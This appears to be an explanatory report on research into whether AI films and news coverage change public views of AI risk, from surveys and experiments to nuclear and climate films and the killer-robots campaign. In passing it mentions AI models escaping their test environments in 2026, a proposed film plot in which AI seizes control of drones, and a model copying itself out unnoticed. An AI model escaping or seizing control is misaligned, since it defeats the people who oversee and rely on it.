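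They also asked people what first came to mind when they thought about AI. Eleven percent mentioned science fiction, but only 35 people (fewer than 2 percent) named *The Terminator* or Skynet. Another 56 (about 3 percent) mentioned AI taking over or the end of the world, while 554 mentioned robots. Frequent viewers of science fiction were more likely than others to mention a science-fiction story but no more likely to describe AI as a danger, so films had apparently given them an example to mention without making them see AI as more dangerous.

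An average of zero can hide opposite effects in different groups, and Brewer and colleagues found some sign of this. Among people who regularly followed technology news, science fiction fans had a predicted support of 2.89 in the autumn, on a scale from 0 to 4, compared with 2.30 for people who didn't watch the genre. But fans who often talked about technology with family, friends or colleagues scored 1.77, compared with 2.65 for fans who never did. Brewer and colleagues suggest that the news, which was mostly positive about AI at the time, made the friendly machines in films seem plausible and the hostile ones exaggerated. Conversations may have had the reverse effect because hostile machines make better stories. These explanations are reasonable guesses, but the patterns behind them are weak and together explained less than 1 percent of the variation in people's later attitudes.

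None of these surveys reported how viewing relates to belief in an AI takeover. Nader, Toprac and colleagues (2022) asked about it in a spring 2020 survey of 1,222 people in the United States, published in *Public understanding of artificial intelligence through entertainment media*. Of these people, 228 (19 percent) thought AI could take over the world. People who said they got information about AI from entertainment were no more likely to think so than people who didn't.

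Whether people found film AI realistic may have mattered slightly more. Of the 455 respondents who thought entertainment media portray AI realistically, 108 (24 percent) believed that AI could take over the world, compared with 33 of the 175 (19 percent) who thought the portrayals were unrealistic. Nader and colleagues report the relationship as statistically significant, but the 5-point gap between these two groups has a margin of error of about 7 points, so it could easily be due to chance. The significance probably comes from the large group with no view on realism, of whom only about 15 percent seem to have believed in a takeover.

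Among respondents who were either optimistic or pessimistic about the future of AI, 83 percent of those who found film portrayals of AI realistic were optimistic, compared with 64 percent of those who found them unrealistic. People who found the portrayals realistic were also less likely to think that AI could replace jobs (54 against 69 percent) or surveil people (45 against 59 percent). Ratings varied by title, with 57 percent of respondents rating the AI in the television series *Black Mirror* as realistic but only 35 percent saying the same of the *Terminator* films.

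### People choose what they watch

These surveys can't establish that films changed anyone's mind. As Riek and colleagues point out, people who enjoy science fiction are probably already interested in technology. This self-selection can produce a large gap between viewers and non-viewers even if films have no effect.

People who watch science fiction can be more likely to support AI even if no film has changed anybody's mind. Suppose that 500 out of 1,000 people love technology, and that 80 percent of those 500 support AI, compared with 40 percent of the others. Suppose 400 of the technology lovers watch science fiction, but only 100 of the others do. Then 360 of the 500 viewers support AI (320 technology lovers and 40 others), which is 72 percent. Among the 500 people who don't watch, 240 support it (80 technology lovers and 160 others), which is 48 percent, or 24 points lower.

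Researchers try to remove such gaps by comparing people who are similar in other ways. The mind-uploading survey adjusted for age, income, religion, politics and how closely people followed science and technology news, and the link between viewing and support remained. But the adjustment may have missed some enthusiasm for technology, because many people who love gadgets don't follow news about them.

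Opinions about AI can also lead people to films about it (reverse causation). *The Terminator*, for example, rose from 20th in American audience demand among pre-2000 films in 2023 to 6th by 2026, according to the Hollywood trade publication TheWrap. Its 1991 sequel rose from 40th to 2nd worldwide. The franchise's American streaming revenue began to climb steeply in early 2023, soon after the release of ChatGPT, and had reached an estimated $169 million by early 2026. Demand for *2001* also rose 64 percent in the four months after ChatGPT came out, according to TheWrap's *AI-Themed Movies Are on the Rise*.

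These films were decades old, so the films themselves don't explain why demand rose when it did. News about AI is the obvious explanation. TheWrap calls the trend an "anxiety rewatch", but a demand ranking can't show why people watched, and some may have been curious rather than anxious. A film can also climb a ranking because other old films lost viewers, or because a larger streaming service started to carry it. The revenue figures come from a model.

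Even so, the trend shows how a survey could mislead. A pollster who asked Americans in 2026 whether they had recently watched *The Terminator* might find that those who had were more worried about AI. This wouldn't show that the film caused the worry, since some of them would have watched it because they were already worried. The same problem affects the question about realism, because somebody who already expects an AI takeover has a good reason to call *The Terminator* realistic.

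Questioning the same people twice reduces this problem because researchers can compare viewers and non-viewers who started with the same opinion. The lack of any overall effect in the survey by Brewer and colleagues therefore deserves more weight than the correlations in the other surveys. But six months is a short time to test cultivation, because someone who had watched robot films since childhood had probably learned whatever they would learn from them long before March 2020.

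### Experiments with films, pictures and reminders

Appel and colleagues randomly assigned students to watch one of two films from 2012 and analysed the answers of 56 of them. Twenty-nine had watched *Robot and Frank*, in which an ageing jewel thief with mild dementia befriends his care robot. The other 27 had watched *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a science-fiction film in which journalists interview an inventor of a time machine. It is about as long and as popular as *Robot and Frank* but has nothing to do with robots. The students answered questions straight after the film and again online about two weeks later.

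The students who watched *Robot and Frank* felt they had a clearer idea of what care robots are for. On a five-point scale, they rated themselves a full point higher than the control group did on items such as "I could name several chores in which service robots could support elderly people". The effect was large, and the gap was still 0.97 points two weeks later. But nobody tested whether the students' ideas about robots were correct. A film could make people feel they understand a technology when they only know a story about it.

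The film did not make students noticeably more willing to use a care robot. Those who had seen it scored 0.16 points higher on willingness right afterwards and 0.12 points higher after two weeks, but these differences could easily be due to chance.

Appel and colleagues put more emphasis on an indirect route. The film gave students a clearer idea of robots, students with a clearer idea felt more strongly that robots fitted their own principles, and those who felt this were more willing to use one. Multiplying the three links gives 1.00 × 0.38 × 0.79 = 0.30 points of extra willingness. But chance decided only which film the students saw, not who felt that robots fitted their principles, so the second and third links are correlations with the same problems as the surveys. The indirect effect is also larger than the film's total effect of 0.16 points. Either the film put students off robots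 in some other way or the numbers are noisy. Appel and colleagues consider the first possibility, since a clearer idea of a technology can also give people clearer reasons to dislike it.

The experiment doesn't offer much support for transportation either. The students found both films about equally absorbing, and the effects of *Robot and Frank* did not depend on how absorbed a student was. In an earlier experiment that Appel and colleagues describe, people who read a short story about a robot found the robot less eerie than people who read an information leaflet about it. So a story can make a robot seem less strange, at least when the robot is pleasant.

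Experiments on portrayals of hostile machines have used much weaker material than a whole film. Bingaman, Brewer and colleagues (2021), in *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI*, tested still pictures on the 1,936 Americans in the March 2020 survey. Everyone read a short definition of AI, followed at random by a sentence about how AI could improve lives, a warning that it "could spell the end of humanity", both, or neither. Participants were also randomly assigned to see no pictures or one of three sets: the products behind Amazon's Alexa and Apple's Siri; friendly-looking real robots; or Skynet's logo, a Terminator and Ultron, the robot villain of a 2015 *Avengers* film.

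The pictures had no overall effect on support for AI, but the texts had a small one. On a scale from 0 to 4, people who read the hopeful sentence scored 2.59 and those who read the warning scored 2.41. Bingaman and colleagues put this difference at 0.17 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely answers spread around the average). Neither group differed reliably from people who had read neither sentence.

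Pictures did seem to matter in combination with text. Support was lowest, at 2.22, among people who saw the film villains, including Skynet, together with the warning about the end of humanity. It was highest, at 2.70, among people who saw Alexa and Siri together with the hopeful sentence. This half-point gap can't be attributed to the pictures alone, because the two groups also read opposite texts. They are also the highest and lowest of sixteen groups of about 120 people each, and even if neither texts nor pictures had any effect, the highest and lowest would differ by about 0.3 points on average by chance. The statistical test for the combination suggests that some of the gap is real, but the true difference is probably smaller than half a point. Even the least supportive group was, on average, slightly in favour of AI.

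Bingaman and colleagues suggest that people who know little about AI don't know what to conclude from a picture without accompanying text. If so, a film villain may be more persuasive when it illustrates someone's argument than when it appears alone. The explanation could also be simpler, since Skynet's logo means nothing to people who haven't seen the films.

Reminding people of films they have already seen avoids that difficulty. In an article for Good Authority, the political scientists Kevin Young and Charli Carpenter describe a survey experiment in which they asked 1,000 Americans about autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without a human decision. Half of the respondents first reported which science-fiction films and series they had seen, and the other half did so after answering the questions about weapons. Researchers use this technique, called priming, to test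 whether bringing something to mind just before a question changes the answer. Neither the reminder nor calling the weapons "killer robots" made a significant difference overall.

People who had seen a lot of science fiction were more opposed to the weapons, and the reminder increased opposition among the most devoted fans. This makes sense, since a reminder can work only on people who have something to remember. But when researchers find no overall effect and then look at smaller groups, they will sometimes find one by chance, so the result needs repeating. The result also concerns only weapons, and a fan may be enthusiastic about AI in general but not want it to decide whom to kill.

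The experiment also bears on the accusation, made by supporters of autonomous weapons, that campaigners use film images to frighten the public. When Young and Carpenter asked people to explain their views, few mentioned science fiction as a reason for their fears, and most gave moral or tactical reasons. *A sci-fi MI- és robotképeinek társadalmi hatása* (Pintér, 2026), a Hungarian review of the research, describes a broader version of this point by Jenny Kitzinger, who interviewed scientists and policymakers. Kitzinger argues that scientists use science fiction as an alibi, blaming it for the public's fears about a technology and so avoiding having to answer them. The survey results support her argument, because if films barely move opinion, they are a poor explanation for why people worry.

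### How small an effect could these experiments detect?

An experiment may find no effect because it was too small to detect one. Its statistical power is the chance that it will detect a real effect of a given size, which is easy to estimate for the experiment by Appel and colleagues.

The experiment had two groups of about 28 people each. The difference between the averages of two groups that size typically varies by about √(1/28 + 1/28) = 0.27 standard deviations by chance alone. By the usual standards, an experiment should have an 80 percent chance of detecting a real effect and no more than a 5 percent chance of reporting one that doesn't exist. To meet both standards, the real effect has to be about 2.8 times the chance variation, or about 0.75 standard deviations. For the students' willingness to use a robot, that is roughly 0.7 points on a five-point scale, which would be a very large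 change for one film to cause.

The effect on clarity was even larger, at about 1.2 standard deviations, so the researchers detected it easily. With 28 people in each group, they would detect an effect as small as the 0.17 standard deviations in the text experiment by Bingaman and colleagues only about one time in ten. That isn't much better than the one time in twenty that they would find an effect when none existed. To detect the smaller effect reliably, they would need about 540 people in each group, or nearly 1,100 in total.

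The results are compatible with anything from a fall in willingness of about 0.3 points to a rise of about 0.7, so the experiment doesn't show that *Robot and Frank* left willingness unchanged.

An effect of 0.17 standard deviations would turn a 50–50 split in opinion on AI into about 57–43. If half of all adults saw a film with that effect, national opinion would shift by more than 3 points, provided the effect lasted. A film with as small an audience as *Transcendence* would barely change it. The 0.17 may not be a good guide to films, though, because it is the difference in effect between two opposite sentences, measured immediately after people read them. A film could have a larger effect because it runs for two hours, or a smaller one because viewers know it is fiction.

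### The missing experiment

A search for experiments from 2025 and 2026 turned up none in which people watched a whole film about dangerous AI. Appel and colleagues warned that a film that shows a new technology as the dangerous result of human arrogance might have a more negative effect than theirs did. Pintér concludes from research published up to 2025 that science fiction's influence on the public is complex and depends heavily on context. That may be right, but small studies would also give conflicting results if films usually had no effect and the exceptions were due to chance.

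The missing experiment wouldn't be especially difficult. Researchers could pay 1,100 people to watch either *Ex Machina* or an equally tense thriller without AI, so that general dread didn't distort the comparison. They could ask viewers what they thought of AI immediately afterwards and again some months later. They would have to exclude people who had already seen the film, which would also remove many of the keenest fans, the group in which Young and Carpenter found an effect.

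Even a large experiment of this kind would test only how one more film affects people who have already seen many. It couldn't test cultivation properly, because hardly anyone in a rich country has grown up without stories about robots, leaving no unexposed group for comparison. If decades of films have made everybody slightly more afraid of AI, or slightly fonder of it, neither surveys nor experiments would easily show it.

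The existing results may also be out of date. The Bingaman, Brewer and Nader studies all use data collected in 2020, when few people had talked to a capable AI system. Many viewers can now compare a film with their own experience of AI, which could weaken its influence. But a scene in which an AI escapes from a laboratory may seem more believable since the summer of 2026, when AI models broke out of their test environments.

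A new experiment should also ask people to explain in their own words what they think could go wrong. Nader and colleagues showed clips from *Terminator 2* to focus groups of students and university staff. Only one participant called a doomsday scenario realistic, and that person thought it would look nothing like the films. In this person's view, an AI that was "very smart in one way but extremely stupid in another way" might destroy the world by accident while trying to optimise some product. This is close to the researchers' argument about wrong goals, but if a survey's only question were whether AI could take over the world, it would group this person with people who expect Skynet.

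## Have films about other dangers changed public opinion or policy?

Nobody has run that experiment on AI films, but researchers surveyed the audiences of two famous films about other dangers. *The Day After* (1983) is about a nuclear attack on the American Midwest. In *The Day After Tomorrow* (2004), global warming sets off a sudden ice age. Both films seem to have made people more worried or more willing to act. But the first had no measurable effect on support for a nuclear freeze, and the second left German viewers less sure that the climate would change.

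There is less evidence about films' effects on governments. In the best-documented case, President Ronald Reagan asked a question about computer security after watching *WarGames* (1983). Most stories about films and presidents combine a real event with a guess about its consequences.

### The Day After

The American network ABC broadcast *The Day After* on 20 November 1983. About 100 million people watched it, according to *‘Remember! it's Only a Movie!’* (Overpeck, 2012), a history of the film's public reception. That was roughly two fifths of the population, whereas under 1 percent saw *Transcendence* in cinemas.

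Supporters and opponents of nuclear weapons both expected the film to change minds. Campaigners for a freeze on nuclear arsenals obtained early copies, organised viewing parties and handed out discussion guides. The publisher of the conservative magazine National Review predicted "ignorant public hysteria". Members of a doctors' group cleared their schedules for the next day to help distraught viewers, but the hotlines received few calls.

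For *Before and after the day after*, Crossen, Smith and colleagues (1986) telephoned random samples of Americans on the evening *The Day After* was broadcast, some before the film and some after it. The two groups' views on armaments and nuclear war hardly differed. The only surprise was a "rally-round-the-flag" effect that helped Reagan, because critics of the film had expected it to damage his policies.

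Schofield and Pavelchak (1989), in *Fallout From The Day After*, found much larger effects by asking about other things. They surveyed households two weeks before the broadcast and again afterwards. In the second survey, people thought about nuclear war more, gave themselves a lower chance of surviving one, had less desire to survive it, and had less faith that their own actions could help prevent it. Even so, they were more likely to say they would take part in activities against nuclear war, especially if they had watched the film.

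The two studies are compatible. Support for a freeze was already as high as eight in ten in 1982 polls, so it had little room to grow. The film also left open how to prevent a nuclear war, so people could easily fit it to the opinions they already had. Overpeck describes a television news programme's interviews about the film with two politically active families, neither of which changed its mind. The Levys, who supported nuclear deterrence, called the film propaganda for disarmament, while the Bartons, who wanted a freeze, called it a slap in the face for the complacent.

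Many of the changes that Schofield and Pavelchak found also appeared among people who hadn't watched the film. The researchers suggest that publicity contributed to its impact, which is plausible after weeks of news coverage. If so, comparing viewers with non-viewers underestimates the effect of a heavily publicised film. But the changes could also have come from other news, as relations with the Soviet Union were very tense that autumn.

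There is little evidence about how long any of this lasted. Six months later, The New York Times spoke to a few high-school students. One, a first-time voter, said the film had helped make nuclear weapons a major issue in deciding how to vote. Another said he and his friends had tired of the subject within days.

### Did The Day After Tomorrow make people more worried?

The main American study of *The Day After Tomorrow* is Anthony Leiserowitz's *Before and After The Day After Tomorrow* (2004). Leiserowitz surveyed one national sample a week before the film opened and another four weeks later, and the second included extra people who had seen the film.

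About 10 percent of Americans saw *The Day After Tomorrow*, according to Leiserowitz's later account of the same name. Among viewers, 83 percent were concerned about global warming, compared with 72 percent of non-viewers. Viewers were also more supportive of climate policy and more likely to say they would change their own behaviour. Leiserowitz concludes that a film can have a social impact "at scale". But even if the film caused the whole 11-point gap, it moved national opinion by only about 1.1 points (10 percent of 11).

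Some of the gap probably existed before people saw the film. Big Think argues that such films attract people who already agree with them and reinforce their beliefs, as *The Passion of the Christ* did with religious Americans. Leiserowitz's adjustments for political and demographic differences may not have removed the effect of this self-selection.

How much self-selection matters depends on why people went. In a German survey of the film's audience, 36 percent gave interest in the climate as a reason. Suppose 36 percent of American viewers also went for that reason and were all concerned beforehand, and the rest were exactly as concerned as non-viewers. Then 82 percent of viewers would have been concerned even if the film had no effect (36 + 0.64 × 72), which would explain almost the whole gap between viewers and non-viewers. In a British survey, however, only 5 percent said they were interested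 in climate or environmental films, and most had simply liked the trailer. With that figure, the same calculation gives 73 percent and leaves most of the gap unexplained. Nobody seems to have published the American figure, so self-selection could explain anywhere from very little to nearly all of the result.

European researchers avoided the problem by questioning the same people before and after the film. *Does tomorrow ever come?* (Lowe, Brown and colleagues, 2006) analysed questionnaires from 301 filmgoers in Norwich, England. Average concern about climate change rose from 4.20 to 4.39 on a five-point scale, or about 0.2 standard deviations. This is close to the difference Bingaman and colleagues found between opposite sentences about AI. Concern about radioactive waste and the loss of species also rose, so part of the effect was a general unease about the environment.

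But the same viewers thought it slightly less likely that they would experience climate change in their lifetimes. Their average fell from 5.55 to 5.32 on an eight-point scale.

The fall was easier to see in Germany. In *Double Impact*, Reusswig, Schwarzkopf and Pohlenz (2004) expected the film to make climate change seem more probable, but matched questionnaires from 1,118 people who saw it in six cities showed the opposite.

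| How probable is a change in the global climate? | Before the film | After the film |
|---|---|---|
| Very probable | 41.8% | 25.7% |
| Rather probable | 49.2% | 62.9% |
| Rather improbable | 7.9% | 10.6% |
| Very improbable | 1.1% | 0.8% |

Few viewers became sceptics. The main change was that people who had been very sure climate change would happen became fairly sure. Reusswig and colleagues suggest that viewers had expected slow warming, mainly in distant countries, and became less certain of climate change when the film showed it freezing New York within days. They admit that this explanation is speculative, but comments in the Norwich focus groups support it. One participant complained of not knowing "where the truth ended and Hollywood started", which weakened the film's impact.

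Leiserowitz's results look more favourable to the film than the European ones, perhaps because Americans were more sceptical to begin with, so more of them could be persuaded. The methods also differed. Leiserowitz compared viewers with other people, while the European researchers compared viewers' answers with those they had given an hour or two earlier. Neither European study had a control group that watched something else, so some of the changes may have come from filling in the same questionnaire twice.

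The drop in certainty seems to have lasted at least a few weeks. Reusswig and colleagues telephoned some of the German viewers about four weeks later and could match 99 people's answers to this question with their earlier ones. Of these, 48 had given the most certain answer before the film, 30 gave it afterwards, and 33 gave it on the telephone. The group was small, and its members had volunteered their telephone numbers.

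Worry may fade faster. Lowe and colleagues held focus groups with 11 of the Norwich viewers a month later, and several said everyday life had soon pushed the film out of their minds. At least one reported recycling more, which does little about the cause of climate change. Leiserowitz ran a third survey after four months, but his later account gives no results from it.

### What viewers learned

*The Day After Tomorrow* combines real science with impossible events. Some scientists thought melting ice could disrupt the Atlantic currents that carry warm water north. But *What's After the Day After Tomorrow*, from the Woods Hole Oceanographic Institution, explains that this would cause regional cooling, perhaps over a decade, rather than a global ice age. Ice sheets also can't melt in a few weeks.

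Viewers learned some accurate science from the film but also absorbed some of its fiction. In the German study, 19 percent of viewers gave the role of ocean currents as an example of something they had learned, and 15 percent gave sudden cold or a new ice age. American viewers were more likely than non-viewers to believe that global warming could cause an ice age.

In Norwich, 83 percent of viewers correctly said that fresh water flowing into the North Atlantic caused the disaster in the film. Only 30 percent mentioned greenhouse gases, although they could give more than one cause. Most viewers therefore knew what caused the disaster in the plot but didn't name the human activity behind it. Similarly, someone can describe Skynet's attack without explaining how an AI might acquire the wrong goal.

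Another British study found the same mixture of motivation and confusion. Inkstain's *Hollywood and Climate Change* (2004) reports that Andrew Balmford and colleagues at Cambridge surveyed some filmgoers before the film and others after it. Those who had seen it wanted to spend more of an imaginary $1,000 on reducing greenhouse gases but were less likely to understand the science. Self-selection can't easily explain this, because everyone surveyed had chosen to see the film.

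A film can also send people to better sources. Leiserowitz and Philip Solomon Hart found that traffic to six websites about global warming was higher from 10 days before the film's release until 19 days after it. Some organisations launched their sites only around the release date and missed the first week of extra interest. The traffic data don't show whether visitors understood what they read.

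### Films and presidents

On 8 June 1983, Reagan interrupted a White House meeting with cabinet members and congressmen to describe the plot of *WarGames*, in which a teenager breaks into a military computer and nearly starts a nuclear war. He asked General John Vessey, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, whether something like it could really happen. The journalist Fred Kaplan (2016) reports that Vessey answered a week later that "the problem is much worse than you think". Fifteen months after the meeting, Reagan signed NSDD-145, a classified directive on the security of government computers.

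The directive exists, and MEL Magazine's *How the Movie ‘WarGames’ Inspired Ronald Reagan’s Cybersecurity Policies* tells the same story with interviews, but it also relies on Kaplan's book, so the two accounts are not independent. According to Kaplan, the president's question set off a series of memos and studies that led to the directive, which is better evidence of the film's influence than timing alone. It is still an inference that there would have been no directive without the film. Most likely the film made the president ask sooner, since Vessey took only a week to answer, which suggests that some officials probably knew about the weakness already and might have got a policy through eventually.

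After seeing *WarGames*, Reagan asked whether the break-in it depicts could really happen, a question with a factual answer. The film also shows a machine that can't tell a game from a war, but the directive that followed was about protecting computers from people.

Reagan's actions at the time don't give much support to the common inference that *The Day After* influenced the arms-control agreements he later signed with the Soviet Union. He saw the film before the public did and wrote that it "left me greatly depressed". But in his diary entry for 18 November, he called it "'anti-nuke' propaganda" and described a plan to present it as a reason to continue existing policy. Secretary of State George Shultz did roughly that on ABC straight after the broadcast.

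Overpeck finds no immediate effect on foreign policy. Reagan still wanted new missiles in Europe, and he sped up research on the Strategic Defense Initiative, his plan for shooting down Soviet missiles. More than a year passed before the United States and the Soviet Union resumed talks on limiting nuclear arms.

Reagan also had other reasons to fear nuclear war. In the same diary entry, he described a "most sobering" briefing on American plans for a nuclear attack. The National Security Archive's *Ronald Reagan and Nuclear War* describes earlier briefings, including what amounted to a crash course in November 1981. According to the National Security Archive, he called the events "really scary" when he learned that Able Archer, a NATO exercise in November 1983, had genuinely worried Soviet leaders. The film may have added to these worries, but nobody can say how much.

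The best-known story about an AI film and a president rests on one remark by Bruce Reed, Joe Biden's deputy chief of staff. Reed watched *Mission: Impossible – Dead Reckoning* with Biden at Camp David in 2023, and later told the Associated Press that if Biden hadn't already been concerned about AI, the film gave him plenty more to worry about. That October, Biden signed an executive order that required developers of the most powerful models to share safety test results with the government. There is good evidence that Biden saw the film, but its effect on the order is a guess. The White House had already said in July, the month the film was released, that it was preparing an order.

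### The campaign against killer robots

Campaigners against autonomous weapons had to decide how to handle films that people already associated with their cause. The political scientist Charli Carpenter interviewed leading campaigners and attended their events for *Rethinking the Political / -Science- / Fiction Nexus* (2016). Research on popular culture and world politics had rarely used such direct observation.

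The films were a problem at first. Carpenter's earlier article *The SkyNet factor* (Good Authority, 2014) reports that a group of worried scientists and philosophers asked established disarmament organisations for help. The organisations refused because of the hype around such weapons, fearing that people would dismiss the issue as science fiction or accuse them of spreading Hollywood-style fears. The international campaign began only in 2013, six years after scientists first raised the alarm, though the association with films was probably not the only cause of the delay.

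When the organisations did start a campaign, they called it the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots. One veteran campaigner explained that it was better to bring up science fiction first and then move on to the real world. The campaign chose a friendly robot as its mascot and said in its first press release that it was not talking about the Terminator. With diplomats, campaigners used the terms "fully autonomous weapons" and "meaningful human control". No campaigner mentioned *The Terminator* or *RoboCop* in the debate at a United Nations meeting in Geneva in May 2014. Carpenter found that the speakers who brought up science fiction there supported the weapons and wanted to make the campaign look hysterical.

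Carpenter's account relies heavily on campaigners, who have an interest in describing their tactics as restrained. But readers could easily check its main claims against public records of the meeting and the campaign's press releases. The survey experiment that Carpenter later described with Kevin Young suggests that the campaigners lost little by avoiding films, since reminding people of science fiction didn't increase opposition to the weapons overall.

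Military officials have used the same films to argue for moving faster. Reynolds (2023), writing in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, quotes Robert Work, who asked while US deputy secretary of defense how America would respond "if our competitors go to Terminators". The danger he described was that an enemy would get the machines first. Reagan had similarly used *The Day After* to argue for the weapons it was supposed to discredit.

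### Should someone fund a realistic film about AI?

*Someone should fund an AGI Blockbuster*, a 2025 post on the forum LessWrong, argues that a well-made film may be the only way to change public opinion about existential risk from AI. It says most people know only *Terminator*-style dangers, which they dismiss as silly, and that articles about the theory won't persuade them. It proposes a film that begins in mid-2025 with flawed chatbots and clumsy AI agents. Progress would be slow at first and then accelerate, and humanity would die in the last few minutes, perhaps because advanced AI models had taken control of drones that people had come to accept. Viewers would leave frightened, with some understanding of alignment and exponential growth, and would then put pressure on politicians.

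The proposal addresses a gap, since few films explain misalignment. One commenter suggests a film about an AI that is only trying to do what people told it to do, and points out that nobody has made one about Bostrom's paperclip factory. Another says two thrillers about misaligned AI were already in production, so Hollywood may pay for the experiment itself.

The post cites *The Day After* and *The Day After Tomorrow* as precedents, but leaves out the unchanged support for a freeze and the German viewers who became less certain. It also says *Slaughterbots*, a 2017 short film about swarms of tiny armed drones, led to policy debates on autonomous weapons, but governments had been debating them in Geneva since at least 2014. It cites research on Al Gore's documentary *An Inconvenient Truth*, but acknowledges that changes in behaviour faded without further coverage.

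A new film is unlikely to reach as many people as *The Day After* did, because viewers in 1983 had only a handful of channels to choose from. Even a hit seen by a tenth of Americans, as *The Day After Tomorrow* was, might move national opinion by no more than about a percentage point. The publicity might have more effect than the film itself, as seems to have happened in 1983.

Raising awareness is also a weaker reason to make the film than it was in 2025, because the polls of September 2026 suggest that its audience would already be worried. The same was true of *The Day After Tomorrow* in Germany, where nine in ten viewers thought climate change probable before they saw it. Many people still lack an explanation of the risk, and *The Day After Tomorrow* explained climate change poorly. A film in which drones spray cities with bioweapons could easily repeat that mistake, because viewers who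 found the drones far-fetched might become less sure about the rest.

A film's ending may also matter. After *The Day After*, people felt less able to help prevent a nuclear war. After *The Day After Tomorrow*, in which many people survive and the American president admits past mistakes, German viewers were *more* optimistic about limiting climate change. The films covered different dangers and were studied in different countries and decades, so their endings may not explain the difference. But a film meant to make people demand new laws risks leaving them feeling powerless if everyone dies at the end.

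AI also differs from the earlier dangers in ways that make the outcome harder to predict. Viewers in 1983 knew about Hiroshima and knew that the missiles existed and worked. Viewers in 2004 had at least seen floods and heatwaves. No one has lived through an AI takeover, and the AI incidents of 2026 harmed few people directly. A film therefore has more freedom to shape how people picture the danger, but viewers will find less to support its story once they have left the cinema.

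Experts also disagree more about AI than they did about nuclear war or climate change. In 1983 they argued about how to prevent a nuclear war, but few doubted that one would be terrible. In 2004 most climate scientists rejected the ice age in *The Day After Tomorrow* but agreed that people were warming the planet, so they could correct the details and endorse the general warning. After an AI film, one respected researcher might say that takeover could be three years away, and another that the scenario was unlikely. Judging by the two families who watched *The Day After*, many viewers would probably believe whoever already agreed with them.

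The audience for an AI film might, however, be less politically divided than the audience for *The Day After* was. Americans had taken sides on nuclear weapons long before that film, whereas Republican and Democratic voters differ fairly little in how they rate the risk from AI. A film could damage that agreement. Conservatives attacked *The Day After* before they had seen it, partly because nuclear freeze campaigners had obtained copies first and built events around it. An AI film could draw similar attacks if activists funded it and released it with a list of demands.

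*WarGames* suggests a more modest aim. The film led Reagan to ask whether the break-in could happen, and a general could find out within a week, without the public having to be convinced of anything. A film about AI could raise a similar question, such as whether a model could copy itself out of a company's computers unnoticed. Testers can investigate that, and a government can order better security even if its citizens disagree about whether AI could end the world.

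## How do the news media frame AI risk?

Weeks of news coverage of *The Day After* may have done as much as the film itself to make Americans think about nuclear war. The news media have covered AI for years, and a common complaint is that the coverage is mostly alarm and pictures of robots.

Most of the evidence suggests that the news media rarely present AI as a threat to human survival. In the New York Times, optimistic articles about AI outnumbered pessimistic ones for three decades. From 2022 to 2024, only about 3 percent of a large sample of English-language articles on AI mentioned extinction or loss of control. Articles expressed more concern after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Reading an article about AI's risks can lower support for the technology, at least immediately afterward. The effect of months of mixed coverage is much less clear.

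### How a content analysis works

Researchers study news coverage with content analysis, which turns many articles into counts. They choose a sample, write a coding scheme that lists what to look for, have several people apply it, and check how closely those people agree.

*Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (Fast and Horvitz, 2016) examined about 8,000 paragraphs that mentioned AI or robots, drawn from the more than 3 million articles the New York Times published from 1986 to mid-2016. Three paid online workers read each paragraph, rated it from pessimistic to optimistic, and marked which hopes and concerns it expressed. The list of concerns had separate items for loss of control, with Skynet and *Ex Machina* as examples, and for a harmful singularity.

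The percentage of articles on which coders agree can be misleading when a theme is rare. Suppose two coders each mark one article in ten, at random, as being about extinction. They will agree on about 82 percent of the articles (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1), nearly always because neither marked the article. Researchers therefore often report Krippendorff's alpha, which is 0 when coders agree no more than chance would produce and 1 when they agree perfectly. If two coders who each marked one article in ten agreed on 90 percent of the articles, alpha would be only about 0.44, or (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82).

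The workers in the New York Times study agreed 70 percent of the time on whether the coverage was optimistic or pessimistic. Optimistic coverage was two or three times as common as pessimistic coverage, so workers guessing at random in those proportions would have agreed 56 to 63 percent of the time. The individual ratings were therefore noisy, though averaging three of them removes some of the noise.

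The counting rule also affects the results. Fast and Horvitz counted a concern if any of the three workers marked it. When they checked this rule on military uses of AI, 19 percent of the paragraphs it picked out were mistakes. Requiring two votes eliminated the mistakes but missed 41 percent of the real cases. The one-vote rule gave a count about twice as high from the same paragraphs.

### Thirty years of mostly optimistic news

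Fast and Horvitz found two to three times as many optimistic as pessimistic articles over the whole period. Articles about AI became much more common after 2009, and both optimistic and pessimistic ones increased. The share of AI articles that mentioned fear of losing control more than tripled from its 1980s level, but that level was very low. Even with the looser counting rule, the workers found only 231 mentions in thirty years.

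The same fear became more common in posts about AI on the online forum Reddit between 2010 and 2015. Fast and Horvitz take this as evidence that the newspaper reflected wider opinion. Journalists and Reddit users could also have been reacting to the same events, such as the warnings from Hawking and Musk in 2014.

Other early studies mostly agree. Chuan, Tsai and Cho (2019) found that five major American newspapers discussed AI's benefits more often than its risks. Garvey and Maskal (2020) tested the claim of negative bias with software that scores the emotional tone of text. They found no such bias in New York Times coverage from 1956 to 2018, or in a broader set of news from three months in 2017 and 2018. *Exciting, Useful, Worrying, Futuristic* (Kelley, Yang and colleagues, 2021) cites this result alongside Fast and Horvitz's.

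Several of the largest of these studies relied mainly on the New York Times, according to a review of the research in *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund, 2024), so their agreement is partly agreement about one newspaper. Nguyen and Hekman found that the tone of four American and British outlets became gradually more negative during the 2010s. *Setting the AI Agenda* (2024) reports that Nguyen also found explicit mentions of risk in 47 percent of articles centred on AI. This is compatible with most coverage being optimistic, because an article can mention a risk and still be hopeful.

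### Did coverage become more alarming after ChatGPT?

After ChatGPT's release, news sites published more articles about AI, and a larger share of them used the language of danger. The best evidence comes from Ryazanov and colleagues, who compared the six months before the release with the six months after, using 5,846 articles from 18 of the most visited free news sites in English. The monthly average rose from 132 articles to 842. The share with at least one sentence about AI that used words for danger, such as risks, warnings, weapons or crime, rose from 37.7 to 44.8 percent.

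Longer articles could explain part of this increase. Articles mentioned AI an average of 8.8 times before the release and 11.8 times after it, which gave them more chances to include danger language. But danger language also grew from 1.76 to 2.19 percent of all the language the software classified, which longer articles can't explain.

An article can use words about danger without presenting AI as the danger, for example when it describes software that catches criminals. Two people therefore read 400 sentences containing such words. One judged that AI was the source of danger in 35 percent of the earlier sentences and 64 percent of the later ones. The other's figures were 31 and 67.5 percent. Much of the increase came from sentences about specific misuses such as fraud, but the share that mentioned only broad or unspecified threats also roughly doubled, to about 30 percent.

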